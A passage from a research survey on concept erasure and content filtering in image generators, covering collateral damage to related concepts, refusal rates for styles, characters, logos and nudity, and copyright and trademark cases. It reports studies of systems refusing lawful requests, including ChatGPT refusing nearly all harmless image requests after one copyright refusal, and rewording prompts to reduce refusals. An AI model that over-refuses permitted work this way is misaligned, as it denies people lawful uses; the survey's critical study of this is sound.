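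An edit can lose related content and still not fully remove the target. After the researchers erased "vehicle", at least 91% of the images made from prompts for particular vehicles still contained one. The results were similar on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. The study covers only objects, so it can't show whether erasing styles or nudity causes the same problems, such as an erased illustrator's palette spreading to other pictures.

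### Methods that protect related concepts

One remedy is to list related concepts that the erasure method should preserve. Amara and colleagues tried this by erasing "cat" while protecting tigers, panthers and other similar animals. Images of the protected animals improved, though some distortions remained. But as the list grew, cats gradually began to reappear, because the features needed to generate a good tiger can also produce a passable cat.

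Another approach is to choose a better replacement for the target. Many methods train the model to treat the target's name as empty text or as something very general. *Fantastic Targets* found that a closely related replacement does less damage to other concepts. The model has to change less if it learns to draw a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English springer. A synonym does the least damage but is also the least effective at erasing the target. The paper's method finds suitable replacements automatically. In a test that erased five of ten objects at once, an image classifier had the correct object among its five best guesses for 95.6% of the pictures of the other five, compared with 97.6% for the unedited model, 56.1% for ESD and 49.5% for UCE. The ten objects, which include churches and parachutes, aren't much alike, so this was an easier test than EraseBench's.

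*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, revised in 2026) compared five types of replacement for ten targets, including Mickey Mouse and the Eiffel Tower. Replacements too close to the target left much of it in place, and very distant ones did the most damage to other concepts. The best were "siblings", which belong to the same category as the target but lack its defining features. The paper's method uses one sibling as the replacement and protects several others. In tests on nine objects and characters, switching from a general replacement to this method cut the share of images that still showed the target from 36% to 0.5%, and CLIP's recognition of close neighbours rose from 91.6% to 92.5%.

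The new method helped less with styles. On a test with 100 artists to keep, the CLIP score for their styles was 28.63 with the general replacement and 27.80 with the new method, compared with 29.03 for the unedited model. Both the erased styles and the kept ones became weaker, partly because the researchers couldn't protect each artist's siblings when some of those siblings were also due for erasure. A company that receives requests from many illustrators with similar styles would have the same problem.

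*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* suggests the opposite, since its method, CARE, did best on styles. The paper measures damage by FID, the statistical distance between two sets of images, with 0 meaning no difference. After CARE erased Van Gogh, the FID for Picasso was 5.86, compared with 6.82 for the best earlier method, and for Caravaggio it was 4.80, compared with 6.84. The result for Andy Warhol was marginally worse. However, none of these painters is as close to Van Gogh as EraseBench's choices, Paul Cézanne and Émile Bernard. When CARE erased only Snoopy, the FID for Mickey Mouse was 4.43, compared with 118 for MACE. When it erased both characters, it preserved the other concepts better than its nearest rival but removed less of Mickey.

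*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of close neighbours. Its method searches Wikipedia titles for concepts close to the target and strengthens them while suppressing the target, then deletes any remaining traces it finds in the half-finished picture. The researchers tested it on dog breeds and flowers. After they erased ten breeds, a classifier still recognised 91.9% of the others, compared with 10.2% for UCE and 1.5% for MACE. In this test, the method activated each edit only when the prompt seemed to call for it, which must have helped. The method also left the erased breeds recognisable in 26.8% of images.

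One cause was the search for neighbours of "chow", which returned a Mexican restaurant chain and the businessman Shou Zi Chew. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" returned sensible neighbours. A living illustrator with a common name could cause the same confusion, and may have no well-documented neighbours on Wikipedia.

Shi and colleagues included McKernan in a smaller test of style, with GPT-5 as the judge. It recognised McKernan's style in 80% of the unedited model's images and 55% after erasure, while recognition of the other artists rose from 83% to 90%. The method evidently spared the other artists but only weakened the style it was supposed to remove. The judge may be unreliable, though, because it recognised McKernan in every image from one version of ESD, and it is hard to see why trying to erase a style would make it more recognisable.

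These methods barely measure how much related content is lost when nudity is erased. *Fantastic Targets*, *SELECT*, Shi and colleagues and *HOSE* all measure side effects with captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Such captions can reveal a general loss of quality. *SELECT*, for example, reduced the number of exposed body parts from 75 to 15 in one comparison, but its FID on the everyday images worsened from 25.8 to 31.6. But the captions are a poor test of the concepts closest to nudity, because a model that had lost every classical nude could still draw a kitchen or a bus well. When the target is an object, the same papers test other specific objects. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this too, with 200 images of each of nine other classes, but uses CLIP and FID for styles.

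Protective methods have therefore come closest to solving the problem for objects. They can also preserve other artists' styles well, though this sometimes leaves the target style recognisable, and they still need testing on living artists whose styles closely resemble those of others. The results for CARE, *SELECT*, *Fantastic Targets* and Shi and colleagues all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FlowErase-RL preserved other objects successfully, which suggests that removal from newer models such as FLUX need not cause heavy losses, but this doesn't show what happens to the styles of an illustrator's closest peers or to the Venus de Milo.

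## Which lawful uses each removal blocks

Even a perfect erasure blocks every lawful use of its target, and those uses differ from one target to another. If a developer erased Iron Man without changing anything else the model could draw, the edit would score perfectly on tests of side effects like that of Saha and colleagues. But a cartoonist who wanted to mock Iron Man could not use the model to draw him, and neither could a newspaper illustrating an article about superhero films.

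### Styles

Copyright covers particular works but not general style, so most uses of a style are lawful. An art teacher might want to show a class how Monet and Van Gogh would each have painted the same harbour. Painters also make homages and pastiches, which work only if people recognise the original.

Artists may want to use their own style, too. Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, gave 13 queer artists access to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks. One of them, a textile and installation artist, used it to sketch ideas for clients. If a developer erased an illustrator's style at her request, she could no longer use the model to make such sketches in her own style, because the edit would apply to every user. If she had a copy of the model's weights, she could probably teach it her style again, since Ren and colleagues needed only 22 paintings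 per artist on average. On a hosted service, the company would have to make an exception for her account.

Erasing a long-dead painter's style blocks the same lawful uses but protects hardly anyone. Van Gogh, the usual test case, died in 1890. A developer could easily exempt such painters by checking dates of death, though copyright usually lasts for decades after an artist dies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) adapted *OVERT*, their benchmark of wrongly refused prompts, to a policy that allows only works by dead authors. The language model that wrote the prompts then switched from video game assets to *Hamlet*, Mozart and Van Gogh.

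Rules about one target can also block lawful uses of another. One participant in the study by Taylor and colleagues wanted a picture of Oedipus and a female sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau, a painter who died in 1898. DALL-E 3 rejected her first two attempts. She blamed a check for bare breasts, so a rule about nudity probably blocked her homage to Moreau.

### Characters and logos

Most lawful uses of a character or logo depend on people recognising it. Parodists of Mickey Mouse have to show him, and a critic writing about how a studio draws its heroines has to show them. News reports show company logos, advertisers show a rival's logo to compare prices, and a realistic picture of a city street contains dozens of logos even if the prompt mentions none. The owner's staff and licensees may also use the character. The law attaches conditions to some of these uses, but an edit that replaces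 the character or logo with a generic one blocks them all.

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) measured how often image generators refuse to draw characters, celebrities and logos. In March 2026, the researchers sent 1,809 prompts about 201 of these subjects to 14 generators. The three models with published weights, which the researchers ran themselves, refused none of the prompts. All 11 commercial models refused some, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for Amazon's Titan Image G2.

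The simplest prompts in Hoag and colleagues' study asked for "a depiction of" a named character, person or logo. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of prompts that gave the name, and most of those they accepted were for logos. A film critic and a seller of pirated T-shirts could both have typed these prompts, so a system that refuses nearly all of them will refuse the critic too. When the prompt described the target without naming it, the 14 models refused only 7–8% on average, so people are refused more often when they name what they want. Of these descriptive prompts, 27–28% produced a recognisable character, celebrity or logo, but that figure is rough because the program that checked the pictures was right only 68% of the time in the researchers' own test. The study didn't test artistic styles, so its results don't show how often generators refuse to imitate a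 named painter.

### Nudity

Art students draw from nude models, and art historians can hardly teach the Renaissance without showing nudes. Medical textbooks, breastfeeding leaflets and sex education all need pictures of the body.

Some rules make no exception for these uses. The content policy in *SafeEditor* (2025), a research project on correcting unsafe images, prohibits nudity in the same sentence as non-consensual imagery and sexual abuse. An early DALL-E policy, reproduced in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), barred both nudity and pictures of people with health problems. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* uses nine terms to define the nudity its method erases, including "bare", "topless" and "buttocks". In a sample evaluation, its automated judge classified a picture of a nude white statue as a violation.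 EraseBench, by contrast, includes the Venus de Milo as something that should survive erasure, so an edit that preserves the statue could score well there and be penalised by the automated judge.

Filters also flag pictures that hardly anyone would object to. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers on more than 22,000 ordinary photographs of people. The worst result came from a classifier released alongside one of the LAION datasets, which flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men in one of the two photo collections. Most of the women were doing everyday things such as eating or playing sport. The researchers traced what had triggered the classifier and often found that it was a woman's face. In one picture, it had reacted to a woman's face although the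 man beside her was showing far more skin.

Stable Diffusion's own checker flagged men and women at more similar rates, 4.1% and 5.5% in the same collection, but it also flagged sausages and doughnuts. Leu and colleagues measured only false alarms, so their results don't show which classifier is best overall.

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers for both kinds of error. They used 143 contemporary artworks that social media companies had censored, 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table gives the percentage that each classifier flagged as unsafe. The version of NudeNet they tested only sorts pictures into safe and unsafe.

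| Classifier | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography. It was more permissive about nudity in general and no better at recognising art. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes more often than male ones. OpenNSFW2 flagged 51% of the female nudes from before 1800 and 21% of those made since 2000, so art historians would have more trouble with it than contemporary painters would. These figures are based on counting all art as safe, which not everyone would accept.

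In the study by Taylor and colleagues, DALL-E 3's filters rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 prompts (19%). Some artists were deliberately testing its limits, but a crochet artist who only wanted reference pictures found it harder to get pictures of women than of men.

### Lawful and harmful requests side by side

Cheng and colleagues compared how often image generators refuse harmless and harmful prompts on similar subjects. A language model wrote prompts that sound risky but are acceptable, then a harmful version of each. Their benchmark counts educational use of copyrighted material as acceptable. The researchers sent each system about 200 prompts of each kind per category (100 for the DALL-E 3 website). The table gives the percentage refused.

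| System | Copyright, harmless | Copyright, harmful | Sexual content, harmless | Sexual content, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| DALL-E 3, through its programming interface | 5.5 | 34.5 | 34.0 | 98.5 |
| DALL-E 3, on the website | 47.0 | 72.0 | 36.5 | 100.0 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3.0 | 11.5 | 62.0 | 99.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 |

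For sexual content, the first four systems blocked nearly every harmful prompt, but they also blocked between a third and two-thirds of the harmless ones. For copyright, most of them let most harmful prompts through and blocked few harmless ones. The DALL-E 3 website was the exception, blocking 72% of the harmful prompts and almost half of the harmless ones.

Ordinary users would see different rates, because the researchers kept only harmless prompts that another model tended to refuse, and newer generators have since replaced these systems. The two categories can still be compared, because the researchers selected the prompts for both in the same way.

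Harmless and harmful images are also harder to tell apart for copyright than for sexual content. Three other AI models judged the images made from the harmless prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, which rarely refused, they judged 22% of the images from the copyright prompts harmful, compared with 6% from the sexual-content prompts, even though they could read the prompts.

### Why an edit cannot take purpose into account

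An edited model produces the same picture from the same prompt and starting noise, regardless of who is using it or what they plan to do with the picture. If a user adds "for a medical textbook", the model treats those words as part of the description and may just make the picture look more like a textbook page.

A developer could still train an edit to distinguish between kinds of picture, for example by suppressing photographs of naked people but preserving anatomical diagrams. That would help with medicine and art history, where the lawful use often looks different from the unlawful one. It would help much less with Iron Man, because a licensed poster and a pirated one can be identical. Bogen and colleagues point out that even courts, with all the facts in front of them, struggle to decide which copying is fair.

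A filter can take more context into account. The rules in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters that must follow different policies, block pictures of exposed genitals and nipples but exempt medical and educational pictures, and nudity that belongs to a cultural custom or a sport such as sumo. Riccio and colleagues found that classifiers recognised artistic nudity better when they used text along with the picture.

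A chatbot can also ask what a picture is for. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards* describes how ChatGPT refused to depict drinking in pregnancy as safe, then offered to help with a health campaign and asked about the user's goals and audience. With account-level rules, a company could let a studio's animators generate the studio's own characters, or let a medical school generate nude images. Because anyone can claim to be a nurse, the company would need to check who its users are.

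Explaining a prompt's purpose helps only somewhat. Cheng and colleagues had the harmless sexual prompts rewritten by adding an educational or scientific setting or replacing sensitive words. Refusals fell from 36.5% to 7% on the DALL-E 3 website, but only from 68% to 50.5% with Imagen 3. About a third of the rewritten prompts no longer had their original meaning.

Systems can also misread context, so that a single copyright refusal blocks later requests for pictures that have nothing to do with copyright. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) began 30 ChatGPT conversations in November 2025 by asking it to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photograph. After it refused, he asked for harmless pictures such as a kitchen and a coffee cup, and it refused 116 of 120 requests. In ten conversations without the watermark request, it refused none of 40. Starting a new conversation ended the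 refusals. The experiment covers only one product on one day.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) found that a GPT model, given the same image-editing request five times, sometimes complied and sometimes refused. The model also refused requests that mentioned gay people at a different rate from those that mentioned straight people.

### Whether users can turn to another tool

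A company might reply that nobody has to use its generator, and this is partly right because the tools differ so much. A parodist whose request Titan Image G2 refuses could use one of the three models that refused nothing in the test by Hoag and colleagues. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Researchers do switch tools. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* used Adobe Firefly, Midjourney and two others to generate faces of patients with 14 diseases, because company guidelines ruled out DALL-E, Gemini and Stable Diffusion.

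But a teacher whose school has approved only one generator can't easily switch, and running a model at home takes suitable hardware and some skill. The alternatives may also have the same restrictions. Hoag and colleagues found that models from the same company had similar refusal rates, possibly because they shared filters. If a developer erases a concept before publishing a model, everyone who builds on that model starts without it. Switching is therefore a weaker answer for nudity than for characters, because Black Forest Labs, for example, also restricts nudity in the models it publishes.

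The reply also undermines the case for removal. If a parodist can easily find another generator, so can a pirate, and removal then does little to protect the owner.

### Blocking too much or too little

Every filter makes both kinds of error, and reducing one usually increases the other. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm done by letting a harmful request through, and B the loss from blocking a lawful one. Blocking does less damage than allowing when pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as

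p > B / (B + H)

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as letting a harmful one through, the company should block only requests that are more likely harmful than not. If letting a harmful request through is 99 times worse, the company should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

*DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion, reports a hand check of a nudity detector on 5,000 pictures. The detector found 97% of the explicit ones, but only 31.5% of the pictures it flagged were explicit. Blocking everything it flagged would therefore stop about 2.2 harmless pictures for each explicit one. That is worthwhile only if letting an explicit picture through is at least 2.2 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, which is clearly true of sexual pictures of a real person who never agreed to them but clearly not of nude studies by an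 artist working alone.

An unwanted logo in a generated image seldom does lasting harm, and its owner can usually demand that the user take the image down. Copies of a popular character can cost the owner significant money, but blocking the character also stops critics from using the generator to depict it, so neither allowing infringing copies nor blocking lawful uses is always the worse error. Victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) may never be able to get every copy deleted.

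For CSAM, B is zero because there is no lawful use to protect. Excessive blocking does harm only by removing other pictures, either because the filter mistakes them for CSAM or because they are deleted along with it. *mOSCAR* (2024), a collection of illustrated web pages, accepted these losses in order to miss less CSAM. It deleted a whole page whenever its classifier gave any picture on that page a probability above 0.4 of being CSAM.

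Families, schools and children's doctors still lose lawful uses. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues examine the much broader measure of removing all children from the training data, which would also take away ordinary pictures of them. In the audit by Leu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 9.1% of the ordinary photographs of children, a higher share than for any other age group. Many of the children the three classifiers flagged were babies in nappies or without clothes.

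Blocking too little can also be unfair. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) warns that if generators refuse sexualised requests about teenage girls at different rates depending on race, some girls get less protection than others.

| Target | Main lawful uses | Does context decide lawfulness? | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living illustrator's style | Teaching, homage, pastiche, the illustrator's own work | Seldom, since general style is free to use | Blocking too much for the public, too little for the illustrator |
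| A long-dead painter's style | Teaching, art history, homage | Hardly ever | Blocking too much |
| A character | Parody, criticism, news, licensed use | Often | Depends on the use |
| A logo | News, comparative advertising, incidental appearance in a scene | Often | Usually blocking too much |
| Nudity without a real, identifiable person | Figure drawing, art history, medicine, breastfeeding, sex education | Sometimes, for example when children may see it | Usually blocking too much |
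| Sexual images of a real adult | Images the person has agreed to | Yes, mainly consent | Blocking too little |
| CSAM | None | No | Blocking too little |

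## What copyright and trademark law ask of developers

Copyright protects expression, the particular creative form of a work. This can include a character such as Iron Man, but not style as such. Trademark law covers names and logos that identify where a product comes from. An illustrator can therefore lose work to imitations that infringe neither right. Papers on concept erasure still often treat an artist's style as a copyright matter. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, for instance, erases artists' styles to deal with potentially copyrighted content.

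The usual test case, Van Gogh, adds to the confusion because his work is in the public domain. Anyone may reproduce *The Starry Night* and sell prints of it, so erasing his style prevents no infringement. The experiment can show that a method suppresses a style, but not that it keeps a model's images from infringing copyright, because no copyrighted works are involved.

### What each right covers

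Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection, and courts treat an artist's general style much the same way. An illustrator can hold copyright in a watercolour of a fox asleep in a teacup, but not in the practice of painting small animals in soft washes. To win an infringement case, she has to show that somebody copied a specific work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts.

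Style can matter to that comparison. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), a New York court found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover of the view west from Manhattan, and the judge counted the similar style as part of the expression copied. But the poster also reproduced details of Steinberg's buildings. A similar style can strengthen a claim about a particular picture, but is unlikely to be enough on its own.

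Characters get broader protection than styles. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of the Batmobile, the federal appeals court that covers California set out a three-part test. A character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and be especially distinctive. Iron Man would presumably pass. A new picture of him can therefore infringe even if he is doing something no Marvel artist ever drew, whereas a new picture in an illustrator's style, of a subject she never painted, ordinarily doesn't. The two cases look alike to an engineer, because in both the model applies a few learned traits to a new scene.

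Copying protected expression may still be lawful if it is fair use. Section 107 of the Act lists four factors for deciding this: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user took, and the effect on the original's market. The US Supreme Court applied the first factor in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Warhol had made a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed it to a magazine. The Court held that this factor favoured Goldsmith despite Warhol's recognisable style, because her photograph could serve much the same purpose, illustrating a story about Prince.

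Under the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, a trademark owner usually has to show that somebody used the mark in commerce in a way likely to confuse customers about who made or approved a product. Owners of famous marks can also object to uses that weaken or tarnish the mark. A coffee chain's logo on a shopfront in a generated street scene would seldom confuse customers or harm the mark, but it might well do so if a rival put it on its cups.

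Trademark law offers defences to people who use a company's name to refer to the company itself, and its provision on famous marks exempts comparative advertising, parody, news reporting and non-commercial use. But in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a case about a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle, the Supreme Court held that parodists get no special exemption from the ordinary confusion test if they use the altered mark as a brand for their own goods.

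These differences affect what a developer should test. The last column of the table is an inference from the legal rules, since no court or regulator has prescribed such tests.

| Target | What the law protects | What the owner must usually prove | What a developer could usefully measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An illustrator's style | Her individual works | Copying of a specific work, and substantial similarity to it | How close the outputs come to her actual pictures |
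| A character | The character's distinctive traits, in any picture | Copying, and substantial similarity to those traits | Whether the character is recognisable, with or without the name in the prompt |
| A logo | A sign of commercial origin | Use in trade and likely confusion | How often the logo appears uninvited, and how legible it is |

The usual style test measures whether a classifier still recognises the painter, but under these standards the law mostly doesn't regulate recognisable style. Recognition is much closer to the legal question for characters.

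### The artists' case

A publisher who would once have paid an illustrator for a book cover can now type the illustrator's name into an image generator instead. The picture may not copy any of her works, but she still loses the commission, partly because a company trained its model on her portfolio.

The US Copyright Office considered this complaint in its reports on AI. The first, *Digital Replicas* (2024), recommended a federal right against realistic digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance. The Office took artists' worries about style seriously but advised against including style in the new right for the time being, noting that copyright and trademark law already offered some remedies.

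The Office gave artists more support in the pre-publication version of *Generative AI Training* (2025). It reasoned that a generator can harm the market for an artist's work even if no output is substantially similar to that work, because it can flood the market with pictures of the same kind, including imitations of style. The Office would count this harm against the developer under the fourth fair use factor, though it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. On this theory anyone may still use a style, but a generator's imitations of it become evidence that copying the artist's pictures for training was not fair use. Erasing the style from the generator afterwards might reduce the continuing harm, but the developer would still have made the copies.

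Two federal judges in California disagreed about this theory in June 2025, in cases about books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria thought market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but ruled for Meta because the authors had offered almost no evidence of it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup said the authors' complaint was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. He held that the training was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not.

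Rights holders are still contesting both decisions. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in a brief against OpenAI in New York that it is a mistake to rely on either and that a robust market in licences for AI training already exists. If that is right, an artist whose pictures a developer copied without paying has lost a licence fee, regardless of what the model generates.

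Kelly McKernan, whose style Gandikota and colleagues erased, sued over Stable Diffusion in January 2023 with Sarah Andersen and Karla Ortiz. Other artists later joined the case, *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The artists allege that the defendants infringed their copyrights by using their pictures to train models, and that the models contain copies of their work. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to proceed because he found the allegations plausible enough to investigate, but he did not decide whether they were true.

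The artists also have claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act. They allege that the company falsely implied their endorsement by publishing their names in a list of styles its generator could imitate. They also make a "trade dress" claim. Trade dress normally means the look of a product or its packaging when customers associate that look with one maker. Here the alleged trade dress is the set of visual elements that recur in an artist's work, so this claim comes closest to protecting style itself. If only the endorsement claim succeeded, Midjourney might satisfy the artists by no longer using their names. If the trade dress claim succeeded, it might also have to suppress the look when a user describes it without a name. The tests on Van Gogh showed that this is considerably harder.

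No answer is likely soon. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway are still proceeding, as are the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney. At a hearing scheduled for 29 September 2027, Orrick will consider whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.

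A newer case also concerns the line between style and expression. EVOX Productions alleges that the training data for Stable Diffusion included about 104,000 of its car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports Stability's reply that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look" consisting of white backgrounds, lighting and camera height. Stability also argues that users, not the company, generate the pictures. These are a defendant's arguments, and a hearing is due in January 2027. The argument about the look is strong if the generated pictures share only those conventions with EVOX's photographs, but it would be much weaker if an output reproduced a particular photograph.

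### Proposals to protect style

In 2023 the software company Adobe proposed that Congress create a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, which would let artists sue people who use AI to imitate their style deliberately and for commercial gain. The right would not cover someone who arrived at a similar style independently, because it requires intent, or an art teacher's demonstration, because that isn't commercial.

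The main argument for such a right is scale. A human imitator needs years of practice and can take only so many commissions, while a generator can produce thousands of imitations in a day. The argument against it is that artists have always borrowed from one another. A right strong enough to stop a machine from imitating Monet could have stopped Pissarro and Sisley from painting as they did. Adobe's intent requirement reduces this danger but leaves courts to decide where one artist's style ends.

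Moayeri and colleagues (2024) tried to draw that boundary in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Copyright cases compare one picture with another, but the researchers argued that style only becomes visible across a body of work. Their tool, ArtSavant, compares an artist's pictures with those of 372 artists from WikiArt, using two methods. The first uses a classifier to guess who made each picture in a set, then takes a majority vote. The second has the advantage of producing results a judge could read. It labels the pictures by colour, technique and other features, then looks for combinations of labels that are common in one artist's work and missing from everyone else's.

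When researchers prompted three popular generators for imitations, only about 20% of the artists appeared to be at risk of having their styles copied. The test used simple prompts and the generators of the time, so it is weak evidence of the risk now. The results from ArtSavant, an early attempt to measure style, also depend on the comparison group. A little-known illustrator might seem unique only because the 372 artists don't include the people who paint like her. ArtSavant can provide evidence of resemblance, but US copyright law still gives artists no general right against the copying of their style.

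### Characters and the case against Midjourney

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have a more conventional claim than the artists, because copyright plainly covers many of their characters. The studios allege that Midjourney trained its models on pictures of characters such as Yoda, Bart Simpson and Bugs Bunny, and lets users generate new pictures of them (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The court has since combined the cases.

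The studios' complaints against Midjourney cover both the training data and the generated images. If the court found only the training unlawful, stopping the generator from drawing Yoda would not undo the infringement, though it might affect what the court ordered. If it found only the outputs unlawful, Midjourney could keep its models and block the characters with a filter or an edit. Deleting the studios' own files from the training data would not reliably block the characters, since CommonCanvas drew Mickey Mouse without being trained on those files.

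Midjourney's main defence is fair use. It also argues that the studios can't complain about a practice they follow themselves. According to Grant, the company told the court that if the studios train models on other people's copyrighted work, that would be strong evidence that the industry considers such training fair. The studios' lawyer has called Midjourney's demand for their records a "fishing expedition". According to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, a magistrate judge ordered the studios in June 2026 to hand over some information about their use of AI, but rejected Midjourney's broader requests as irrelevant or legally privileged. Midjourney asked for a review of that decision.

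Evidence about industry practice would matter much more to whether developers may train on copyrighted work than to whether their models may generate protected characters such as Yoda. Training a model on photographs from the web doesn't mean a studio accepts that a competitor may sell pictures of the studio's characters.

The studios have obtained a good deal of evidence in return. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September 2026 requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the images, videos and captions used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios should therefore be able to count how often each character appears in the data, which outside researchers can only estimate.

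Another dispute is over whether developers are responsible for what their users do. A company can be liable for its own copying and, in some circumstances, for contributing to its customers' copying. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in a case about the internet provider Cox, and Midjourney has moved to dismiss the studios' contributory claim on that basis. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was still pending in mid-October.

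The outcome could affect how much a developer has to do about characters. If liability requires an intention to promote infringement, a company that only knows its model can draw Bart Simpson is in a better position than one that advertises it. A filter would then be useful evidence of good intentions, even if some pictures got through. But Midjourney's motion concerns only the contributory claim, so even if it succeeds, the company will still face the claim that it copies and displays the characters itself.

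### Watermarks and the Getty judgment

England's High Court of Justice gave the fullest ruling on logos in generated pictures in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The picture agency Getty Images puts watermarks on the photographs it displays online. Stable Diffusion was trained on many of these photographs, and its pictures sometimes included a garbled "Getty Images" or "iStock" (a Getty brand) watermark. Getty claimed that this infringed its trademarks.

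Mrs Justice Joanna Smith considered three kinds of infringement under section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. The first involves an identical sign on identical goods or services. The second involves a similar sign that is likely to confuse the public. The third involves a sign that damages or unfairly exploits a mark with a reputation, even without confusion.

Getty partly succeeded on the first two. The judge found that iStock watermarks generated by version 1 of Stable Diffusion infringed when people used the model through Stability's own services, and that a Getty watermark generated by version 2 also infringed. The finding about version 2 rested on a single picture of a Japanese temple garden. For two later models, Getty had no evidence that anyone in the UK had generated a watermark. The judge described her findings as "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

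Many users knew why the watermarks appeared, so confusion was not certain. One wrote on Reddit that the model had seen the watermark on enough training images to associate it with stock photos. But another user, who had found a prompt that produced an iStock watermark more than half the time, asked Getty whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stability licensed its material. The judge accepted this as evidence that some people would suspect a commercial connection. She thought people were less likely to suspect one the more distorted the watermark or the picture was, so each example needed its own assessment.

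The claim about reputation failed because Getty couldn't show that the watermarks had changed anyone's economic behaviour. Stability also hadn't gained an unfair advantage from the watermarks, since users don't want them and usually throw away pictures that have them.

Stability argued that its users were responsible because they wrote the prompts. The judge disagreed, because users don't choose the training data and Stability could have filtered out the watermarked images. She held Stability responsible even for version 2 models that people downloaded and ran on their own computers, because it had trained those models and published their weights. She did not hold it responsible for the copies of versions 1.1 to 1.4 that CompVis, a university research group, had published on its own pages. A company that trains and releases a model can therefore be responsible for logos in the images it generates,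 even when the company can no longer filter them.

This reasoning applies less clearly to characters. The judge relied heavily on the fact that nobody asks for a watermark, and she suggested that people who deliberately try to generate something may see themselves as responsible for the result. Someone who types "Darth Vader" is asking for the character, so a company sued over that picture has a better argument about the user's role than Stability had over the watermarks, though not necessarily a winning one.

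The watermarks also show that erasing a logo by name may not keep it out of images. Getty's experiments produced them with prompts such as "Obama, news photo", which contain neither "Getty" nor "watermark". In this respect, unwanted watermarks are more like unrequested nudity than like a character such as Iron Man.

Cleaning the training data seems to have helped. From version 2 onwards, Stability tried to filter out watermarked images, and Getty could not generate any iStock watermarks with version 2 in its experiments. The judge inferred that the filter had been at least partly successful, though Getty's own watermark still appeared.

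Removing every watermark may not end the complaints. In the EVOX case, the photographer's company objects that generated pictures lack its watermark, which it treats as unlawful removal of copyright information. Stability replies that these are new pictures, not old ones with the watermark removed.

### Whether a model contains copies

Getty had begun with much larger copyright claims, and most of them never reached a decision. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced the allegedly infringing pictures. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), a law firm's commentary, calls this blocking "negative matching". Getty accepted that the block had given it substantially what it could have won.

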